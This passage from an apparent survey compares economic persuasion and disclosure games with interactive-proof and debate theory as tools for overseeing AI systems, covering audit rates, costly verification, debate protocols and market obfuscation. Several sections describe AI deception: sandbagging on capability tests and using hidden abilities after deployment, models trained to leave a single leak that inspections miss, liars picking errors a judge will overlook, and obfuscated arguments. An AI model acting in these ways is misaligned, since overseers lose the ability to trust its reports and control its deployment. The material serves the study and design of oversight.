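In the wage example, the side with more cases is right by definition, because the politician wants to know which side has more. Glazer and Rubinstein's majority rule has the same property. For most questions, whether the true answer has more arguments is an empirical question, and a rule that measures quantity will magnify any error in assuming that it does. If the side with 8 cases were right, random ranking would pick the wrong side 99.8% of the time.

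When a single fact decides the question, the debater with more supporting evidence can be wrong. Suppose a system must pass all ten checks to meet a standard, and it passes nine and fails one. The debater claiming that it meets the standard has nine results to cite, and its opponent has one. If the judge ranks the ten results at random, each debater cites its highest-ranked result, and the higher-ranked citation wins, the false answer wins 90% of the time.

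The strength of evidence can matter more than the amount in less extreme cases too. Kovařík and Carey consider debates in which the pieces of evidence are independent, so their effects on the odds multiply. Suppose the true answer has 20 pieces that each double the odds in its favor, and the false answer has five that each quadruple the odds against the true one. All the evidence together favors the true answer by 1,024 to 1. But in a five-round debate each side uses its five best pieces, and the judge favors the false answer by 32 to 1. She is undecided after ten rounds and favors the true answer only if the debate continues beyond that.

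The number of arguments also depends on how someone divides the evidence. If the weaker economist could split each of the 8 cases into five regional reports, he or she would have 40 items and 91,390 bundles of four, and would win 72% of the time. The politician prevents this by fixing a list of 200 historical periods in advance. An AI debater that can produce endless variations of the same point makes such a list more necessary and harder to write. The rule counts only the arguments a debater can find, so a stronger debater with a weaker case may find more.

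When a question depends on one fact, a supervisor can decide it by refutation instead of by the quantity of evidence. She lets one debater claim that the system passed all ten checks, and the other wins only by showing a failure. The number of passes and the way anyone divides them then don't affect the verdict, which is correct unless there is a failure the opponent cannot find.

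## What the judge can achieve by checking: evidence, audits and commitment

When no opposing debater can refute false claims, the judge can check them herself, but checking takes time or money. Economists have worked out how much she can learn from a few checks and when she must commit to them in advance.

### How often to audit

Suppose a false claim gains the speaker g if nobody checks it and costs the speaker F if the judge catches it. If she checks claims with probability p, a lie earns (1 − p)g − pF on average. Lying does not pay if

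p ≥ g/(g + F)

When F is four times g, she needs to check only 20% of claims.

In the code example, the judge can limit her audits to reports of "safe," since the speaker never gains by calling safe code unsafe. An honest speaker says "safe" one time in three, so if she audits a fifth of those reports, she audits one submission in 15 and is always right. If a right decision is worth 1, this beats rejecting everything as long as an audit costs less than 5. Auditing every submission is worthwhile only if an audit costs less than 1/3.

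*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) traces this line of research to Townsend (1979), who studied an insurer that cannot see a policyholder's wealth but can pay to learn it. Such an insurer has no reason to check a report that would bring the policyholder no money.

The calculation assumes the judge keeps auditing a speaker she believes to be honest. Suppose an audit costs 0.1. If she can commit to the 20% rule, audits cost her about 0.007 per submission. If she can't, she audits only when at least 10% of "safe" reports are false. In equilibrium, the speaker therefore calls about 6% of unsafe code safe, which makes exactly 10% of its "safe" reports false. Her audits and mistakes then cost her 0.037 per submission, more than five times as much.

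A larger penalty F helps the judge only if she can commit, because she can then audit less. Without commitment, the cost of an audit determines how often the speaker lies, so raising F makes audits rarer but does not reduce lying.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same problem when the auditor is also an AI model. They start from Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the chance and severity of punishment. They argue that developers can treat alignment in the same way, as a matter of choosing rewards that lead to good behavior. In their game, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides which answers to send for a costly review. The equilibrium audit probability is the one given above. The solver behaves well with probability

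(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

With a reward of 10, a cost of 1 and no penalty for false alarms, this is 90%, however harshly the designer punishes the solver. To improve the solver's behavior, she has to change the auditor's rewards.

Agarwal and colleagues show that this equilibrium is not stable in general, so models that learn gradually may never settle at it. When the solver behaves well, the auditor learns to stop auditing, and then the solver learns to misbehave. They propose a controller that keeps adjusting both models' rewards during training. In programming tasks with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, this method reduced hallucinated solutions by up to 52% relative to the best baselines. A solver trained without an auditor ended up declining to answer almost every problem. The experiments support adaptive rewards for tasks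 where an audit can establish whether the answer was right.

If an audit exposes a particular lie with probability s, the condition for deterring that lie becomes ps ≥ g/(g + F). At s = 10% and F = 4g, the speaker gains by lying even if the judge audits everything. To deter the lie, the judge would have to audit everything and raise the penalty to at least 9g. If an audit would never expose the lie, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

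Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI agents need not cost any money and have no upper limit, so penalties in AI training can be large. But a model that is rarely audited has few chances to learn from them, and a large penalty also punishes honest answers severely when an audit is wrong.

### Who can imitate whom

Checks can also work by limiting which false claims a speaker can make. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies settings where the messages available to a speaker depend on the truth. Examples include hard evidence and tests that catch large exaggerations but miss small ones.

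This matters for the revelation principle, which economists use to find the best rule for a judge who can commit to one. The principle holds that if she can get an outcome from speakers who respond strategically to her rule, she can get the same outcome from a rule under which they tell the truth. Under the new rule, she uses each speaker's truthful report to work out what he would have said under the original rule, then acts as if he had said it.

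Green and Laffont showed that this can fail when some lies are impossible. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) reproduces their example with three types of speaker. Suppose the types are AI systems with reliability scores of 70, 75 and 80. Each can overstate its score by 5 points without detection, but none can claim a score above 80. All three want approval, and the judge wants to approve only the systems that score 75 and 80.

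She can do this by approving any system that claims 80. The system with 75 exaggerates and gets approval, while the system with 70 can claim no more than 75. She makes the right decision every time, even though one system lies. No rule that keeps both systems truthful does as well, because she would have to approve a claim of 75, and the system with 70 would then make the same claim.

The revelation principle holds if imitation satisfies the *nested range condition*, which requires that A can pass for C whenever A can pass for B and B can pass for C. Small exaggerations violate it, because the system with 70 can pass for 75 and one with 75 can pass for 80, but the system with 70 cannot pass for 80. Evidence that a speaker can withhold but not forge satisfies it, since a speaker who can drop one document and then another can drop both. Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest that the condition may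 be too restrictive for many economic problems.

Strausz restores the principle by letting the rule specify both what evidence a speaker must present and what the speaker gets. The system with 75 states its score honestly, and the rule then requires it to submit an inflated report showing 80. The system with 70 cannot produce that report, so it gains nothing by claiming 75.

### Checking one part of a claim

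Sometimes the judge can check only part of a claim and can respond to a lie only by rejecting the claim. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a speaker who always wants acceptance and a judge who can check one of two aspects. Suppose each aspect of a project has a score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the project deserves acceptance if the scores add up to at least 1.

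If the speaker says nothing, the judge can check the first aspect and accept if it scores at least 1/2, which gives her an error rate of 1/4. If she instead lets the speaker choose which aspect she checks, and accepts if it scores at least 2/3, her error rate falls to 1/6.

No rule can do better. A project that scores 0.6 on both aspects deserves acceptance, while projects that score (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6) do not. A speaker with either bad project can say anything that a speaker with the good one can. Checking the first aspect cannot distinguish the good project from (0.6, 0.3), and checking the second cannot distinguish it from (0.3, 0.6). For any such trio, the probabilities of a wrong decision on the three projects must add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein find enough non-overlapping trios to show that the overall error rate is at least 1/6.

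Random checks work better for some questions. Suppose a program is acceptable if at least two of its three modules work, each module has an even chance of working, and the judge can test only one. If she accepts whenever the speaker can show that module 1 or module 2 works, she is wrong in two of the eight possible states, or 25% of the time. If she instead asks the speaker to name two working modules and tests one of them at random, a program with only one working module passes half the time, and her error rate falls to about 19%, the lowest possible. The speaker must not know in advance which module she will test.

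With two aspects, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. If a share δ of speakers deserve acceptance, rejecting everyone gives an error rate of δ. Asking for both scores and checking one at random gives an error rate of at most (1 − δ)/2, because an undeserving speaker has to lie about at least one score and is caught at least half the time. The smaller of the two rates cannot exceed 1/3.

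The judge can follow the best rule without committing to it in advance. Suppose the speaker in the project example shows a score of 0.6 on the first aspect. The judge infers that the second score is below 2/3, since otherwise the speaker would have shown that one. The project deserves acceptance only if the second score is at least 0.4, which has a probability of 40%, so she prefers to reject it. If the speaker shows 2/3 instead, the probability is exactly 50%, so she is willing to accept. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that in every two-aspect problem with finitely many states, some optimal rule is also the judge's best response in an equilibrium.

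### When commitment adds nothing

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) extends this result from decisions to accept or reject to rewards of any size. In its example, a simple version of Dye's model, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half the professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad news and are worth 30. The professors with good news show it and earn 90. The rest show nothing, and the dean pays them their average value of 50.

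The dean cannot do better by promising in advance to reward candor. To learn bad news, the dean would have to pay professors who reveal it at least as much as those who stay silent. Professors with bad news are worth less than those with no evidence, so paying them more would move at least one salary further from the professor's true value. The dean therefore does best by paying both groups 50, which is also what happens without a promise.

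Hart and colleagues prove that the two outcomes coincide under a few conditions. The speaker must want the highest reward whatever the truth is, and must be able to reveal all or only some of the evidence. Whatever the judge believes, her payoff must rise with the reward up to some ideal level and fall beyond it. They also assume that the speaker reveals everything if hiding evidence would earn the same reward, which rules out equilibria where the judge ignores good evidence.

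They apply the result to the right to remain silent. A court gains no accuracy by promising not to hold a defendant's silence against him, so they conclude that the law should let courts count silence against defendants. An AI overseer would likewise gain nothing by promising to ignore missing evidence, provided she knows how likely the system was to have evidence.

Commitment can help when speakers want different things. In another of their examples, half of all professors have no evidence, are worth 60 and want as much pay as possible. The other half have bad news, are worth 30 and want a salary close to 50, because higher pay would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, all of them stay silent and earn 45. The dean does better by committing to pay 30 for bad news and 70 for silence. Both amounts are 20 away from 50, so the professors with bad news lose nothing by revealing it. The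 dean's average squared error falls from 225 to 50. This requires commitment, because once the bad news is revealed, the dean would rather pay the silent professors 60. An AI system that wants a moderate amount of autonomy rather than the maximum could give its overseer a similar reason to commit.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend the result to several speakers. They prove that, for a class of problems with evidence, the judge gains nothing from commitment or randomizing and loses nothing by requiring a rule that works whatever the speakers believe about one another. Ben-Porath and colleagues build the best rule from separate disclosure games between the judge and each speaker. They also state that some problems with costly checks are equivalent to problems with evidence, so the same methods solve them.

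### Choosing among several proposals

Suppose three AI systems each propose a research project, and an overseer can fund only one. Each system knows its project's value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and cares only about getting the funding. The overseer can learn a project's exact value by paying 0.18. If she funds a project at random, she gets 0.50 on average. If she always checks the project with the highest claimed value and funds it if the claim is true, she gets 0.75 − 0.18 = 0.57 on average.

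In the 2014 paper, Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that a *favored-agent* rule is best for her. She picks one system, say A, and sets a threshold of 0.6. If both other systems claim values below 0.6, she funds A's project without checking. Otherwise, she checks the project with the highest claim and funds it if the claim is true. This rule lets her skip the check 36% of the time and raises her average payoff to 0.60.

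No system can gain by lying. If B or C has a project worth less than 0.6, exaggerating its value can only lead to a check that exposes the lie. A's claim makes no difference when the other two claims are low, and when either of them is high, A can win only by passing a check. The overseer needs no penalty beyond refusing the funding, but she must commit to checking in advance, because she would be tempted to skip checks on systems she expects to be honest.

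The threshold t* balances the cost of a check against its benefit. Without a check, A's project is worth 0.5 on average. If the best rival project is worth t*, choosing the better of the two after a check yields the average of max(A's value, t*) minus the cost c. With these uniform values, the two are equal when

t* = √(2c)

which gives 0.6 when c = 0.18.

When the systems differ, the judge should favor the one whose projects are harder to check, better on average or less variable. Being favored never hurts a system's chances and usually improves them, so a developer could gain by making its system's projects harder to check. The theorem also assumes that the projects' values are independent, which may not hold if the three systems are copies of one model.

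Sometimes the overseer can check a claim only after awarding the prize, and can then take back only part of its value. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) finds that, with many competitors, the best rule draws the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it. Suppose a liar who wins keeps 20% of the prize. Competitors below the threshold will then be honest only if honesty gives them at least a 20% chance of making the shortlist.

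### Hiding an ability

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that tie a model's deployment to evaluations of its abilities. A model that expects a high score to lead to restrictions has a reason to underperform on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. In Bergemann, Koh and Morris's framework, systems can hide abilities but not fake them, so a more capable system can pass for a less capable one.

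This kind of imitation satisfies Green and Laffont's condition, and Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for it. The designer can therefore limit her search to rules under which the system reports its type honestly and then does what she recommends. A "report" can be a test score, a track record or behavior during training. The designer has to deter misreporting and disobedience together, because a system might hide an ability during testing and then use it after deployment. This can happen without the system planning to deceive, since training that removes only detected misconduct can favor systems that misbehave when nobody is watching.

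Their sandbagging example uses the same kind of conflict as Crawford and Sobel's model. The AI system observes the right action, a number θ between 0 and 1, but prefers θ + b. Its capability is the highest action it can take. The overseer tests the system and then sets a cap on its actions, such as a spending limit. If she knew its bias b, she would set the cap at 1 − b, unless the system's capability was already lower. A cap of ā binds for every θ from ā − b to 1, and the best single action for that range is its midpoint, (1 + ā − b)/2. Setting ā equal to this midpoint gives ā = 1 − b.

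The judge can enforce different caps only if systems that demonstrate more ability get looser ones. Otherwise, a capable system would deliberately fail the harder test to get the looser cap. Suppose a weaker system can take actions up to 0.8 and a stronger one up to 1, and the judge is equally likely to face either. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other 0.4.

| More biased system | Best caps if she knew which system she had | Best caps she can enforce | Her average squared error |
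|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker one | 0.6 for the weaker, 0.9 for the stronger | The same | 0.042 |
| The stronger one | 0.8 for the weaker, 0.6 for the stronger | 0.71 for both | 0.047 |

Without any test, the judge's best policy is a cap of 0.71 for both systems, with an error of 0.047. Testing therefore helps her only when the weaker system is more biased. In that case, the stronger system gets its looser cap by passing the harder test, which the weaker one cannot pass. As in the dean's problem, commitment would not help her in either case, because both systems want the loosest cap they can get.

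Bergemann and colleagues also consider bias that first rises and then falls with capability. In that case, the best policy gives systems of intermediate capability a common cap and loosens it for those that prove they are capable enough to be in the less biased group.

Each of these policies requires the overseer to know how bias changes with capability. Suppose she sets caps of 0.6 and 0.9 because she believes stronger systems are less biased, when they are in fact more biased. The stronger system then chooses to pass the harder test, and her average error rises to 0.064, which is higher than it would be with no test.

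Better tests could also change which systems can imitate others. Bergemann and colleagues mention methods that inject a small amount of noise into a model to try to uncover hidden abilities. If such a method reliably exposed sandbagging, the judge could enforce caps of 0.8 and 0.6 even when the stronger system was more biased. Training a model to show its full ability may be less reliable. Bergemann and colleagues cite Jang and colleagues (2026), who found that models avoided the actions that would have revealed an ability, so training never reinforced those actions.

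## Interactive proofs and persuasion games compared

The judge in the economic models lacks a fact and may pay to learn it. Computer scientists have mostly studied a judge who has all the information she needs but not enough time to work through it. Their central model is the *interactive proof*, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. A prover with great computing power exchanges messages with a verifier who has little, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the prover's claim.

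*Neural Interactive Proofs* gives the standard definition, which allows for two kinds of error:

- *Completeness:* if the claim is true, the verifier accepts it from the honest prover with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- *Soundness:* if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

The two error rates must add up to less than 1. Repeating the protocol can then bring both close to zero.

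Suppose a prover claims that two large network diagrams are different, meaning that no renumbering of the nodes turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one diagram by tossing a coin, renumbers its nodes at random and asks which diagram it came from. If the diagrams differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the renumbered diagram gives no information about the coin toss, so the prover is right half the time. A false claim therefore survives 20 rounds with a probability of one in 1,048,576. This probability doesn't depend on the verifier's prior belief about the diagrams, and she never has to compare them herself.

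### A dispute over a million steps

With two provers, the verifier can use their disagreement to find the error. Suppose a program counts the primes from 1 to 1,048,576, testing one number at each step. Alice says the final count is 82,025 and Bob says it is 82,026. The verifier asks both for their count at the halfway point. If they disagree there, the verifier looks for the error in the first half, and if they agree, in the second. The verifier then repeats the question for that half.

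| Numbers tested so far | Alice's count | Bob's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 82,025 | 82,026 |
| 524,288 | 43,390 | 43,391 |
| 262,144 | 23,000 | 23,001 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| 561 | 102 | 103 |
| 560 | 102 | 102 |

Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, 20 rounds leave a single step. At that step, Bob has counted 561 as a prime. The judge finds that 561 is 3 × 187, and Alice wins. Bob could have given other false counts, but the search always ends at a step where he accepts the true count before it and gives a false one after it.

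The same method explains why debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with no time limit and with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question. A computer with S bits of memory has at most 2^S states, so it must finish within 2^S steps or repeat itself forever. S rounds of halving reduce a computation of 2^S steps to one step.

The debaters, however, must know the state of the computation at the halfway point. With 100 bits of memory, a computation can take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The debate takes only 100 rounds, but a computer running a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years to finish the computation. Irving and colleagues therefore assumed debaters of unlimited power. They presented the theorem as an analogy and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

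### Why human judgment calls for a second speaker

Shamir showed in 1992 that a single prover of unlimited power can also prove any claim in PSPACE. An opponent therefore does not enlarge the class of problems the judge can settle when the computation is precisely defined. An opponent can help when some steps depend on human judgment, such as whether a contract clause is fair. Shamir's result requires a mathematical description of every step, and nobody has one for a human judgment, so computer scientists model the human as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. In a debate, the judge can still find the disputed step and answer that one question herself.

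In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. Their alternative uses one prover and works for robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. If a conclusion can be false only when more than 5% of the answers are wrong, a judge who checks 60 answers at random has a more than 95% chance of finding an error when the conclusion is false. If any one wrong answer could change the conclusion, she has to check them all.

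Another solution is to use signed answers, which resemble the hard evidence in disclosure games. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) let whoever answers a question digitally sign the answer, so a prover can quote a physician's judgment or a laboratory result but cannot forge one. One prover can then efficiently prove any computation of this kind without an opponent, and the conclusion need not be robust, but everyone must trust the signer.

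### Limiting the honest side's work

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) drop the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power and require it to win using only polynomial computing time, even against a liar with no limit. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the computation itself. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows.

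Their simplest protocol uses *cross-examination*, in which the judge and debaters can question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate with each other. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that place. If the debate were about a long contract, the judge would read a few sentences of it.

Human judgments also vary from person to person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a human would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

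Small errors in such probabilities can add up over many steps, so the protocol requires a limit K on how strongly the final result responds to them. If every probability is off by at most δ, the chance of a final "yes" must change by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of T, which is about 1,000 for a million steps. The published protocol takes 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples of the disputed judgment, which is about 20 million even when K = 1. The theorem shows how the number of judgments grows, but its constants are too large for use with human raters.

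It also covers only arguments that people could have checked in full, given enough time, and assumes the debaters can predict human judgments accurately.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge must inspect. Suppose a circuit of 1,048,576 logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that gate, one for Alice's value for the gate and two for her values for its inputs, which makes 23. In general, the judge needs to read at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

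A debate judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on those she has already read, could read fewer than 2^ℓ different bits across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all of a million input bits, she must be able to reach any of them, so she needs about 20 queries. Choosing the queries at random saves at most about three. The problems that debate can settle with a number of queries proportional to log n, where n is the input length, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows some fixed extra information for each input length.

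These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. A bit also represents much less work than a human judgment, since most of the 23 bits only identify the step the judge must check, and her effort goes into deciding whether that step is right.

Bob's single objection does the same job as the refutation that removed all mistakes from Glazer and Rubinstein's five-aspect debate.

### One claim treated both ways

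The two theories differ in four main respects:

| | Interactive proofs and debate theory | Persuasion and disclosure games |
|---|---|---|
| Why the judge needs help | Working out the answer would take her too long | She lacks information |
| Cases the result covers | Every case, including the worst | The average case, given her prior beliefs |
| What it says about the speakers | An honest strategy wins for the side that is right | Which strategies the speakers will choose, given their aims |
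| How the judge decides | By a rule fixed in advance | By choosing what is best given her beliefs, unless she can commit |

Suppose an AI system reviews a program with 1,000 functions and reports that none of them leaks passwords. As in the earlier code example, one program in three is safe, and the judge deploys a program if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe. She inspects ten functions at random.

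A computer scientist considers the worst case, in which only one function leaks and ten inspections miss it 99% of the time. An economist considers what a typical unsafe program looks like. If unsafe programs typically have leaks in 200 functions because programmers copied the same faulty code, ten inspections miss all of them only 11% of the time. Finding no leaks then raises the probability that the program is safe from 33% to 82%, and the judge decides correctly 93% of the time overall.

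The economist's answer depends on where the programs come from. If an AI system writes them and training rewards it for passing inspection, it may learn to leave just one leak. A clean inspection then raises the chance that a program is safe to only 34%, and the judge should again reject every program. Worst-case analysis is therefore appropriate when the speaker can choose the case, but it can be far too pessimistic otherwise.

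Even if a test is sound, the judge shouldn't always believe its result. Suppose a better test passes every safe program and 1% of unsafe ones. If one program in three is safe, a program that passes is 98% likely to be safe. If only one in 1,000 is safe, a program that passes is only 9% likely to be safe. The verifier in an interactive proof accepts in both cases, because her rule is to accept any program that passes. The judge in a persuasion game, such as the one in Titova and Zhang, acts on her beliefs, so she would reject the program when only one in 1,000 is safe. If she added a second, independent test with the same error rate, only 0.01% of unsafe programs would pass both, and a program that did would be 91% likely to be safe.

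Fixing the verifier's rule also gives her commitment power, so unlike the judge who audited reports of "safe" code, she cannot skip checks when tempted.

Adding an opponent that can refute the claim by naming one leaky function, as in the earlier example of a program with 200 functions, makes the protocol complete and sound, whatever the judge's prior beliefs. But soundness here means only that the opponent *can* win by naming a leak. If training rewards both systems for deployment, the opponent will not report leaks and the judge will accept unsafe code. An economic model would predict this failure, while the soundness proof rules it out by assuming an honest opponent.

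Computer scientists have also compared how difficult that opponent's task is under different protocols. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduces prover-estimator debate, in which every dishonest strategy can be beaten, but the winning reply may depend on the strategy in a complicated way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a protocol for the same class of problems, with one honest strategy that works against every dishonest one.

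In its example, a claim is true if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are lies. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have at least a 25% chance of exposing a lie. Repeating the debate raises his chance. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could make a false claim look true, and a random check would find that lie only 2% of the time. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that neither can do appreciably better by being dishonest, whatever the other does.

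The password claim also shows the difference between limited computing and limited information. The judge has all 1,000 functions in front of her, so the ideal Bayesian reasoner of economic theory would already know whether any of them leaks and would not need a speaker. An economist can represent her uncertainty by treating the answer as a hidden state, but this leaves out the calculation that would give her the answer. Complexity theory has the opposite limitation. If the leak depends on a server setting that only the AI systems have seen, more computing power will not help her, and neither will a debate unless someone can show her the setting.

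### Paying for the truth

*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) combines the two approaches. The prover has unlimited computing power and cares only about its payment, which the verifier designs so that the prover earns the most by telling the truth.

Their main example is counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula, but the method also works for counting primes. The prover states a count, which implies a share p of primes among the 1,048,576 numbers. The judge draws one number at random and tests it. Let b be 1 if it is prime and 0 if it isn't. She pays

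2 − 2(b − p)²

If the true share is q, the average payment is

2 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)²

which is highest when p = q. The prover does best by stating the exact count, although the judge has tested only one number and never verifies the total.

But the incentive to be exactly right is tiny. Saying 82,026 instead of 82,025 lowers the average payment by about two trillionths, while the random draw changes the payment by 1.7. A trained model would have almost no chance of learning the difference from this reward, and a small interest in a false answer would outweigh the incentive. Theorists call the loss from a wrong answer the *utility gap*. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, show that a verifier who cross-checks several paid provers can settle more problems than the classic multi-prover model allows, under standard complexity assumptions, even if the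 gap must stay above a constant.

With many rounds of messages, a single prover can prove exactly the problems in PSPACE, whether or not it is paid. Payment makes a difference when the number of rounds is fixed. A paid prover then needs only one message for counting problems that most complexity theorists believe have no short classical proofs.

### Who moves first

Prover-verifier games specify the order in which the prover and verifier commit to their strategies. One example from Anil and colleagues is a disclosure game with hard evidence. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the prover wants the verifier to say 1. The prover can send the message "1" only in state 1 and "0" only in state 0, but it can send a blank message in either state.

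If the prover commits first, the game becomes Bayesian persuasion. The prover's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to 1. This function is concave, like the square-root reward in the earlier persuasion example, so the prover does best by revealing nothing, which causes the "flood-the-zone" failure.

If the verifier commits to a rule first, she can require proof, but she must choose the rule before she sees the question. Otherwise the best rule is to give that question's right answer and ignore the prover, which teaches her nothing about checking.

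When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, they could settle on an outcome where the verifier ignores all messages. Anil and colleagues prove that gradual learning avoids this in their small example if the prover starts by sending every available message some of the time and the learning rates are suitable. In their proof, the verifier adjusts much faster than the prover. The verifier learns what "1" means while the prover is still sending it by chance, and the prover then gains by sending "1" whenever it can. The result supports Milgrom's assumption that the judge can read a certificate, but only for a game with one bit of information.

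Anil and colleagues' result that equilibria correspond to good protocols relies on a single message and restricted strategies. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this correspondence can fail without those restrictions. They instead use a game with many messages, in which the verifier minimizes the sum of her worst error rates on true claims and on false claims. The valid interactive proofs are then exactly the approximate equilibria in which she commits to her strategy first. Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for a verifier who faces a helpful prover and a sneaky one.

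Ordinary training minimizes average error, but soundness depends on the worst case. A verifier who always misjudges the same 1% of programs and judges the rest correctly has an average error of 1% but no soundness. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which good average performance carries over to the worst case, and they propose adding a third player that searches for the hardest problems.

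### What each theory leaves out

Debate theory usually treats the human's answers as correct by definition, or as correct on average. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its result for an algorithmic verifier and notes that an actual human would need a separate formal treatment. Human error matters because a liar can choose to lie where the judge is likely to miss it. If Bob has to pass off one composite number as prime, he should choose 1,022,117, which is 1009 × 1013 and looks prime to most people, over 561, which is plainly divisible by 3. The judge's accuracy on typical questions is therefore a poor guide to how often she will catch him.

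Economic models usually leave out the work of finding an answer. The speaker knows the state, and the judge can work out what every message implies in equilibrium. Heckett and Conitzer's proof that designing a perfect debate rule is NP-complete shows how unrealistic these assumptions can be.

Dye's model comes closest to including the work of finding evidence, because its speaker has evidence only with probability q. In debate, q could stand for the chance that an honest debater finds the flaw in an opponent's argument. But Dye treats q as fixed, while a dishonest debater can lower it by building an argument whose flaw is harder to find.

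## Obfuscation in markets and obfuscated arguments in debate

Shops, like dishonest debaters, can gain by being hard to understand, which economists call *obfuscation*. By the logic of unraveling, a shop with a good price should state it clearly, and buyers should assume the worst of any shop that doesn't. Economists have found several reasons why unraveling can fail even when shops compete, but only some apply to debaters.

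### Shops that waste the buyer's time

In *A search cost model of obfuscation*, Ellison and Wolitzky (2012) study shops that can make buyers take longer to learn the price, for example by adding pages to a website before the final charge appears. Buyers can't see how slow a shop is until they visit it.

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply and is worth $100 to every buyer. Half the buyers see both prices for free. The others visit one shop at random and then decide whether to visit the second. If each visit takes time worth $4.50 to a buyer, and the shops can't change how long it takes, they choose prices at random between about $3.30 and $10, with an average of $5.50. A buyer who finds a price of $10 expects to save $4.50 at the other shop, which is not quite enough to make her go.

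Now suppose the shops can waste her time, and each minute of shopping bothers her slightly more than the last. A shop that charges $10 can add a few cents to its price and keep her a little longer. She is then slightly less willing to start again elsewhere, so she pays. Shops can do this at any top price below $100, so in equilibrium the top price is $100 and the average is $55. A buyer who finds a price of $100 would save $45 on average at the other shop, so the shops must waste enough of her time that she would give up about $45 to avoid another visit. Once the wasted time is counted, buyers who have to spend time comparing prices gain almost nothing from a product they value at $100.

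Faster websites would not lower these prices, because the shops would replace whatever delay the technology removed. A monopolist would have no reason to waste its customers' time, since they have nowhere else to go. A debate judge has to hear both sides, so a debater can't keep her away from the opponent. But the judge chooses how many claims to check, and a debater with a false claim gains if the judge runs out of time before checking it.

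In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, a slow shop affects only its own visitors. *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) models firms whose complicated prices keep some buyers from learning about the market. Buyers see roughly how complicated prices are overall and then learn either all of them or none, so each firm's complexity discourages all buyers from learning. In the two-shop example with a top price of $100, if the share of buyers who know both prices fell from a half to a quarter, the average price would rise from $55 to $77. In a debate, only the side that would lose a clear exchange benefits when the judge stops trying to follow the arguments.

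### Fees that no rival wants to expose

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) ask why competitors don't expose each other's hidden charges. In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. The hotel advertises it for $80 and makes up the difference by charging $20 for extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Guests don't think about the extras when they book.

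A rival could charge $100, include the extras and warn guests about the first hotel. But a guest who knows about the extras can avoid them, with inconvenience equivalent to $10. The first hotel would then cost her $90, counting the inconvenience, compared with $100 at the rival. The warning would cost the first hotel money without winning the rival any customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing."

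A hotel that hides the extras and charges $20 for them sells them only to inattentive guests. One that openly charges $10 can sell them to everyone, because at that price they aren't worth avoiding. Hiding the extras therefore earns more from them only if over half of guests are inattentive. If 60% are, competition brings the room price to $88, and an attentive guest spends $98 in total, which is still less than the open hotel charges for the room and extras together.

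This curse does not affect two debaters with opposite goals, because correcting the judge's mistake gives one of them the win. It could affect companies that sell AI models. If a cheap model overstated how carefully it had checked its work, a competitor that exposed this might only teach users to double-check the cheap model.

### Complicated reports in the laboratory

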